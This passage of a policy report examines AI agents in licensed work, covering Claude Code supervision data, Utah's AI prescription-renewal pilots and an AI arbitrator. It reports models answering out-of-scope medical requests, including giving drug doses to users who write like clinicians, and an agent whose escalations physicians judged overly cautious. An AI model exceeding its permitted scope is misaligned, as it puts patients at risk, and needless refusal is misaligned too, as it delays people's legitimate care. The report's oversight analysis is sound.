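The same model can also score very differently in two studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental-health answers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but to only 12% of its answers to patients in the later test. Studies of medical images conflict too. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1–2% on chest X-rays by late 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning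 and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on low back pain, reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but 28% of answers about images. The wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer greatly affect the results, so a trend is credible only within a study that put the same questions to every model.

A model can give a referral and still recommend treatments itself. The answers that Flathers and colleagues collected named 494,328 treatments and other resources, about 14 per answer, and recommended 85% of them. The models did limit their advice somewhat more for patients than for clinicians. When asked simply what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, they suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked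 specifically about medication. Models gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians and in 4 of 265 mentions to patients and relatives.

This resembles a scope restriction, but the researchers used no system prompt, so the models presumably learned it in training. It is also weak, because a patient can get the name of the drug by asking a more direct question and can get the dose by writing like a clinician.

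The loss of disclaimers matters more if users heeded them. Reis and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclaimers have little effect on users, but also a study in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that users may take a statement such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty instead of a reason to be careful. The MyCity chatbot displayed a similar notice above its wrong answers.

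### Supervision of a coding agent

An agent's role can also grow when people check less of its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this with data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

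Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

People may supervise the agent less as they come to trust it, as theories of automation bias predict. Anthropic favors the explanation that they supervise differently, with new users inspecting every step and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company points to its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent's work needed less correction, it may have been reasonable for staff to check it less.

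The interruption figures support Anthropic's reading less than they seem to. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users corrected the agent less often overall. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

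The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that some people may simply have been changing a default they disliked.

Turning on automatic approval is a deliberate act that leaves a record, but a user who clicks "approve" forty times without reading is recorded as having supervised forty actions. Real checking could therefore have declined more than the figures suggest. Planting errors and seeing whether users catch them would be the best way to choose between the two readings.

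Claude Code also hands decisions back to people. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. But it may not have been asking at the right moments. On Anthropic's public API, through which other firms run their own agents, human involvement appeared to fall from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

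These findings are mostly about programming, not licensed advice. Claude Code sessions overwhelmingly involve software, which also accounts for nearly half of the actions on the API, where no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. A programmer can run the code and step in when a test fails. A broker has no such test for a price estimate or a recommendation before it goes out. Anthropic says that users may be slower to stop approving each action where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, and that the difficulty of checking could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance. But people in those fields may instead turn approvals off just as readily as programmers do and notice fewer of the mistakes.

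Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. That may be good advice for code, but where the law requires a licensed person to be responsible for a treatment plan or an appraisal, having someone able to intervene may not be enough.

### What home buyers tell surveys

The home-selling assistant would get many requests for reserved work if popular survey figures are right. *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (Han, 2026) reported in June that 82% of people use AI for property insights, 53% would buy a home with no human involved, and 25% would be very comfortable doing so. These figures come from two surveys taken seven months apart, and the original questions support weaker claims.

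The 82% figure comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults by Realtor.com, a property listings site, on 7 and 8 August 2025. Florida Realtors' *Most Americans Use AI for Housing Market Info* (2025) attributes the figure to "Americans", but everyone in the sample either wanted to buy or sell a main home or had done so in the past two years. "Insights" could mean anything from information about local schools to the value of a particular house. Respondents rated estate agents as the most accurate source of market information, ahead of AI.

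Both of the other figures come from one question in a survey for Veterans United, a mortgage lender. *More Than Half of Buyers Comfortable With AI-Driven Homebuying* reports that the research firm Sparketing surveyed 400 people online in March 2026 who intended to buy a home within three years. The 53% said they would be *comfortable* buying without direct human involvement, which is not the same as planning to. That group includes the 25% who said "very comfortable", so the two figures don't conflict.

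Veterans were more enthusiastic than civilians on every major question. For example, 77% of veterans trusted mortgage information from AI, compared with 59% of civilians. The overall figure of 68% is halfway between the two, so veterans probably made up about half of the sample, far more than their share of American home buyers. A representative sample would probably have produced less than 53%.

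Other surveys give very different results:

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Prospective buyers and current homeowners | Have used AI for home-buying research | 20% |
| Bankrate, published December 2026 | Home buyers | Have used AI in the past year | Almost 60% |
| Realtor.com, August 2025 | Recent or intending buyers and sellers | Use AI for property insights | 82% |
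| Veterans United, June 2026 | 859 prospective buyers | AI should support the decision, not be the main decision-maker | 77% |
| Cotality, early 2026 | Prospective US buyers | Trust AI tools to help find a home | 16% |

GAAR's *AI Becomes Early Step in Homebuying Journey* reports the Bank of America figure, and KTRH's *Almost 60 Percent of Home Buyers Have Used AI* (2026) reports the Bankrate figure. Homeowners who aren't moving have little reason to research a purchase, which may explain much of the gap between 20% and 82%. Attitudes depend heavily on wording. *Americans are turning to AI to survive a brutal housing market* (LaForge, 2026) reports that 37% would let AI buy their next home with "minimal human involvement", but in Veterans United's June survey, 77% wanted AI only in a supporting role. According to Cotality, a property data firm, the share of American buyers who trust AI to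 help find a home fell from 30% in 2025 to 16% by early 2026.

People's behavior is a better guide than what they say they would be comfortable with. Real Estate News' *1 in 2 home shoppers open to buying without human help* (2026) cites a National Association of Realtors finding that 88% of buyers and 91% of sellers still use an agent. The association represents agents, but the figures are so high that few people can be handing the whole transaction to AI.

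None of these surveys measures demand for valuation, negotiation or lease interpretation separately. The closest figure is from Veterans United, where 89% said they would share personal financial information with a lender's AI tool in exchange for customised mortgage guidance. Anecdotes suggest that people ask for valuations too. PAR's *How Are Homebuyers Using AI?* quotes the economist Lisa Sturtevant on someone who posed to ChatGPT first as a house's seller and then as a buyer who had made an offer on it. ChatGPT responded that the seller's price should have been higher and the buyer's offer lower. These answers could pass as bargaining advice, but neither party could safely treat them as a valuation.

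### How often people ask chatbots for advice

David Deming, a Harvard economist and a co-author of OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversation records, told Marketplace (2025) that the largest use is "practical guidance", meaning personally tailored advice and instructions. Much of this guidance, such as workout plans, would not require a licence.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare and that a quarter of its more than 800 million regular users ask about it every week. The figures cover all healthcare questions, so they don't show how many people wanted a diagnosis.

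A study of Claude comes closer to counting requests for tailored advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, a count that excludes requests for objective information or general opinions. According to the University of Michigan, health and wellness made up 27% of this group and personal finance 11%, which works out to about 1.6% and 0.7% of the 639,000. Some users asked about medication doses or routes to immigration, and some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford a professional.

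These percentages are small, but the questions can be serious. A Stanford group that Anthropic gave access to its data found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or finance. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the group classified nearly a quarter of the legal and financial conversations as high-stakes, compared with 12% of all conversations that contained an actionable task. Anthropic (2026) also saw tax requests surge just before the American filing deadline on 15 April, when many people have a rule to interpret and little time to find an accountant.

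Usage records of this kind are little help in understanding firms' own assistants. The outside researchers' samples came only from people on Anthropic's consumer plans and, according to Anthropic, contained nothing from business or API customers, so an estate agency's assistant that runs on Claude would not appear in them. People probably also ask an agency's assistant for different things, since they come to it about a particular house.

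### From requests to uncorrected answers

Usage data, supervision data and disclaimer counts measure different things, and a firm could easily mistake one for another. Let *q* be the share of requests that are out of scope, *a* the share of those that the agent answers anyway, and *c* the share of the improper answers that a person catches in time. The share of all requests that end in an uncorrected improper answer is

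*U* = *qa*(1 − *c*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests to the home-selling assistant are out of scope, the assistant answers five of them, and the broker catches three of those answers. Two improper answers reach clients. If twice as many people ask for valuations, four reach clients, although neither the assistant nor the broker has changed. If demand stays the same but the broker stops checking, all five reach clients.

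Surveys and usage records help to estimate *q*. Anthropic's study of agents is relevant to *c*, but only for code. Disclaimer counts don't measure *q*, *c* or *a*, because an out-of-scope answer is still out of scope if it includes a warning. Controlled tests such as OffTopicEval measure *a*, but on agents that researchers built rather than ones that firms have deployed to clients.

The usage records and most of the surveys indicate that many people want tailored advice from machines. The disclaimer study and Escher and colleagues' audit suggest that newer models do less to discourage them. The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity makes people careless. As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more, but they also interrupt more often, and Cotality found that buyers' trust fell as AI became more familiar.

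Modest changes in the three numbers can have a large combined effect because they multiply. If *q* rises from 5% to 7.5%, *a* rises from 10% to 15%, and *c* falls from 60% to 40%, the number of uncorrected improper answers per 1,000 requests rises from two to nearly seven. A firm could estimate all three by having a licensed person classify a random sample of its agent's conversations each month.

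## Supervised pilots that widen scope in stages

Utah already requires a check of this kind from companies whose AI agents renew prescriptions. Licensed physicians review the agents' decisions, at first before any drug reaches a patient, and the state uses the results to decide whether physicians can review fewer of them. The American Arbitration Association has let an AI system draft rulings in some construction disputes, but a human arbitrator is responsible for every ruling. Utah and the association both openly gave AI work that had been reserved for people, so outsiders can examine the terms.

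### Utah's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government suspends certain rules for one company for a fixed time. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024. It works through "regulatory mitigation agreements", which the *Utah Code* defines as permission to use AI despite a law or rule that might interfere. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement, but the agency that regulates the work, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must sign it too.

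According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these agreements are mainly meant to gather evidence. A pilot should help the state decide whether a rule needs updating and, if so, how. Only the legislature, or the agency through rulemaking, can then change the rule for everyone.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Such a signal protects a company less than a written policy of enforcement discretion, such as the FDA's guidance on software for clinicians.

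### What Doctronic's agent may do

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed their agreement in October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

The agent may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement limits it to a list of about 190 common drugs, with no controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

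For example, a patient who has run out of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle. The agent reads the label and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health or allergies have changed. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal, which reaches the pharmacy marked as coming from an AI system. If Surescripts shows a different dose, or her answers suggest a complication, it must escalate the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

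Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. In the later phases that physician may never have looked at the case, and the Division has agreed not to discipline anyone merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the agent authorised. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Patients can still sue, so someone remains answerable in court, but the physician risks much less by being named on a renewal than by signing an ordinary prescription.

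### Three phases of shrinking review

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

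Some press accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, describes reviews of a 10% sample starting in phase two, which would leave most of the 1,000 patients' renewals unreviewed.

Patients lose the most protection between the first two phases. The physician can stop a bad renewal in phase one but can only discover it in phase two, perhaps after the patient has taken the tablets for several days. The agreement sets no deadline for her review.

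The agreement also lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no passing rate. As signed, it would have let the agent advance once it had handled enough patients, without having to meet any stated level of performance.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

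Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report these results only as percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the total was probably a few hundred cases at most. If there had been exactly 250, the percentages would mean roughly this:

| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Cases per 250 |
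|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 164 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 16 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 48 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 22 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually found the renewal acceptable. The state also reports that at least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Because the second physician checked only renewals that the first had doubted, the second review could only raise this figure. Having a second physician also check some of the 164 renewals that the first had accepted would have shown how often the first was too lenient.

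The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs their agreement to advance. Even an honest reviewer with a long queue may accept a plausible recommendation more readily when her employer hopes she will. The state's office has started an independent review. This partly answers a criticism in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which noted in March that nobody had planned one.

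Another weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent didn't learn that a patient's kidneys had deteriorated, the physician might not know either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer. Their agreement is better evidence of how well the agent reasons from a file than of whether the file was complete.

Other evidence is limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page despite its title, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. When its agent and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

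The office had no robust evidence of benefit at that point. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety data first and measure health and economic effects later. Putting safety first makes sense, but the state had justified the pilot in January with the hope that easier renewals would keep people from lapsing in their treatment. If the agent's role expands before anyone measures that effect, the state will be accepting a risk for a benefit it has only assumed.

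The evidence from before the launch came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care visits. The agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends more on what has changed since somebody else made the diagnosis.

### What 250 cases can prove

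Suppose that physicians had found no errors at all in 250 renewals. By the formula for clean checks, the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. An agent with that error rate would make 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. If the physicians had found a single error, the limit would rise to about 1.9%.

Many of those mistakes might be trivial, such as renewing an allergy tablet that the patient no longer needs. Serious mistakes are rarer, so they are harder to detect. If one renewal in 2,000 led to serious harm, a trial of 250 renewals would have an 88% chance of containing no such case. After 1,250 renewals, the chance would still be about 54%. The first two phases can therefore reveal whether an agent is often wrong, but not whether it is safe enough for a whole state.

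The mix of drugs makes the 250 cases even less informative. Spread evenly over 190 drugs, they come to fewer than two each. In practice, common drugs such as amlodipine would make up most of the cases, and many others would not appear before the agent started renewing them unsupervised. The cases are also not fully independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. One patient's incomplete history could therefore affect several renewals.

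The state has since corrected part of this. Each group of medications now advances separately, after the agent has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups match the classes in the original drug list, which has at least nine, the agent needs at least 2,250 reviewed renewals before the last group advances. Physicians also keep checking less common groups for longer. Blood thinners, for instance, are a small class in which mistakes can kill, and they will probably take much longer to reach 250 prescriptions than blood pressure drugs.

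The limit of 1.2% then applies to each group, but single drugs within a group can still go almost untested. A single month's sample in phase three is also weak evidence. If the agent handles 1,000 renewals in a month, physicians will check between 50 and 100. Fifty clean checks rule out only error rates above about 6%. A year of samples would eventually reveal a persistent fault, but a sudden one could go unnoticed for months.

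### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who don't get this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

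Pavelle told Axios that the company was following the process as designed, with a physician overseeing every prescription in the first phase (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two offices that had signed the agreement replied that the program was already operating at the ordinary standard of care because physicians were still approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the program before launch and that the state could modify or cancel it at any time. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and complained that such letters should result from public meetings. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

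The reply adequately addresses the demand for immediate suspension. While a physician approves each renewal in advance, the agent does little more than prepare her file, so stopping the pilot would have protected few people. But the reply deals poorly with the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it, because doctors chosen by the state are no substitute for the board the state set up to advise on medical licensing. It also leaves open what should happen in phase two, when the agent would authorise renewals before a physician had seen them.

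The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often less thorough than the board describes. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out that covering physicians often work through queues of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients would otherwise go without the drug. The memorandum cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, though easier renewals would prevent only some of them.

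The office admitted that the comparison has limits. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. A patient's history also matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

Because of that weakness, the office considered requiring the agent to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not a blood test, a new diagnosis or a hospital stay. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and ask for a reason when they decline. It rejected a strict requirement, partly because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most.

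This last argument is doubtful. The same memorandum gives metformin, statins and thyroid function as examples of where laboratory results help, yet the list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memorandum also proposed a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was also on the list.

After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the office proposed removing flecainide from the drug list. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had left it in. Flecainide controls an irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous rhythms, especially after a heart attack, and a pharmacy's records would not show that a patient had had one. The memorandum also proposed banning renewals of short courses of steroids and asking patients about bleeding before renewing any of three drugs that prevent clots. A physician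 would take over if the patient answered yes to any of the questions.

Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate that some patients take for headaches. The office's published contract changes include these removals and the new rule on medication groups, but not the questions about bleeding or the blood tests. Doctronic may have adopted those without changing the contract.

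The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages on a claim to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. It now reports that its agreements forbid participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

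When Fierce Healthcare looked at the program seven months in, the office and the board had set up a joint working group to consider new proposals before approval. The dispute ended with the pilot still running under somewhat tighter limits and the board consulted on future pilots. That outcome was reasonable, but it depended on the board finding out while physicians were still checking everything. If the board had learned of the agreement a year later, patients might already have been taking flecainide that no physician had approved in advance.

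### Tuning the agent

Doctronic hopes to widen the agent's role. Pavelle expects to add drugs once the company has shown that the system is safe, and mentions injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs, which the first list excluded. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many of its escalations overly cautious.

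Adding new drugs requires an amendment because the agreement confines the agent to its list. Tuning, by contrast, changes how readily the agent approves a renewal but leaves the drug list, the phase and the written rules unchanged. The 31% figure does indicate a problem, because each unnecessary escalation delays a patient and takes up a physician's time. But an agent that escalates less will probably also approve some renewals that it had been right to escalate. Physicians' findings about the cautious version would then be poor evidence about the new one.

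The agreement has no rule that restarts the count of 250 after a substantial change, although that would be sensible, even though it describes regular updates and using clinical outcomes to train the agent as part of the program. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in JAMA Health Forum of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. In the data sheet that TechTarget quotes, the state welcomed the agent's caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. That statement is reassuring about current officials' attitude, but it is not binding.

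### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah has also widened its sandbox by admitting other companies. Legion Health's agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three more pilots that the state added in October 2026. August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programs for women, though neither had begun by 8 October. Nolla Health is allowed to diagnose acne and write the first prescription for it.

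Nolla patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the agent produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The agent can choose only from approved topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

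The newer agreements set numbers that Doctronic's lacked. Those for Legion come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed afterwards | Later monthly sample | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, size not given | Over 98%, then over 99% |
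| Nolla | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients | 10% | 95% |

Doctronic's agent reached 91% agreement with the first physician, which would have failed both of the other companies' tests. Its overall rate falls to about 85% if overly cautious escalations count as disagreements. However, Doctronic's physicians often disagreed with one another, so a company that requires 98% agreement may have trouble reaching it even with a good agent, and will be tempted to use reviewers who seldom object. Having two independent physicians review every case, as Nolla does, guards against that better than raising the threshold.

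Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before each step. Its first stage is small, so if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, which just meets the standard, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, because most mistakes will lead to a rash or a few wasted weeks. It is more worrying that the agent relies on patients to report a pregnancy, since doctors generally avoid tretinoin in pregnancy.

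Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal law raises questions Utah cannot waive. Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and it is unclear whether an AI tool may write a first prescription.

Utah's pilots moved from renewing prescriptions to diagnosing a condition in nine months. By then, Doctronic's original term had not ended, and the state had not published strong evidence that Doctronic's agent helped patients. Each agreement widens scope in stages, but the sandbox doesn't require one pilot to succeed before the state admits a more ambitious one. The office could fairly argue that acne is a safer condition than heart disease for testing first prescriptions. Still, Doctronic's phases alone show little of the expansion in AI prescribing in Utah.

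### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association is a non-profit that administers private alternatives to court. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties. Both must agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The association developed the system using past construction awards (arbitrators' decisions). The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and signs.

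This is rule interpretation with more at stake than in the question about the tenant's terrier. Suppose a contractor hits rock while digging a foundation and claims $60,000 for the extra work. The contract requires written notice within ten days. On day eight, the contractor texted the owner's site manager a photograph of the rock with the words "this will cost more". Someone has to decide whether a text message counts as written notice, whether the manager could receive it on the owner's behalf, and whether the owner gave up any objection to the notice by telling the crew to carry on.

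The restrictions remove some of the difficulty. Without witnesses, nobody has to judge who is telling the truth from how people give evidence. A dispute between two parties involves fewer conflicting claims than one among a dozen subcontractors on a large site. Both sides agree to the process, so neither can complain later that it didn't know a machine was involved. The EU's AI Act would probably still treat such a system as high-risk, because its rules on courts also cover alternative dispute resolution.

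By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had issued no award. Parties may have been reluctant to go first, or few disputes may have met all the conditions. Either way, the association had no record from real cases to justify a wider role.

Such a record would also be harder to interpret than Utah's. The association could count how often human arbitrators change the draft, but an arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft may overlook an argument it leaves out. A better test would give the same documents to several arbitrators who had not seen the draft and compare their awards with the system's. If they split three to two on whether a text message is written notice, it would be hard to call the system's answer an error. The test would still show whether the system decided any cases in a way that none of the arbitrators did.

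### Who decides, and whether a step can be undone

Doctronic now needs Utah's approval to move its agent into the next phase. The state is a more credible judge than the company because it earns nothing from the renewals. The AAA, by contrast, runs its AI arbitrator, decides which disputes the arbitrator may hear, and charges fees for its services. The parties provide the outside check, since an arbitrator has power over them only because they agreed to it.

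That check is strongest when the parties consent after the dispute has begun and know what is at stake. If large contractors wrote AI arbitration into their standard contracts, a small subcontractor might accept it along with forty other clauses to get the job. The number of disputes the system decides could then grow rapidly without any new decision by the association, although each party would formally have agreed.

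Utah has stronger evidence than the AAA for any decision to widen scope, because its reviewers can count disagreements by drug and follow what happened to patients. The AAA would have to rely mostly on other arbitrators' opinions. On the four-part test for authorised expansion, Utah's pilots do well on having a decision made by a named body, but less well on evidence.

Utah's office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, a severe adverse event triggers an automatic return to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no such trigger, so someone at the office would have to act. The agreement's first term ran out in October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision, which is a useful safeguard because officials must look at the results. Closing the pilot would be harder, though,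 if thousands of patients without a doctor had come to depend on it.

Reversing a single decision can be harder than ending a pilot. A pharmacist can cancel a bad renewal before the patient collects it, but nobody can undo a stroke that it causes. The AAA can stop using its AI arbitrator in the next case, but a party that lost because of a misread clause has little recourse. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about what a contract means. Reviewing awards after they are issued, as Utah plans to do with renewals in phase two, would therefore do little for the losing party. This is a strong reason for a human arbitrator to keep reviewing every draft in full before signing it, however good the drafts become.
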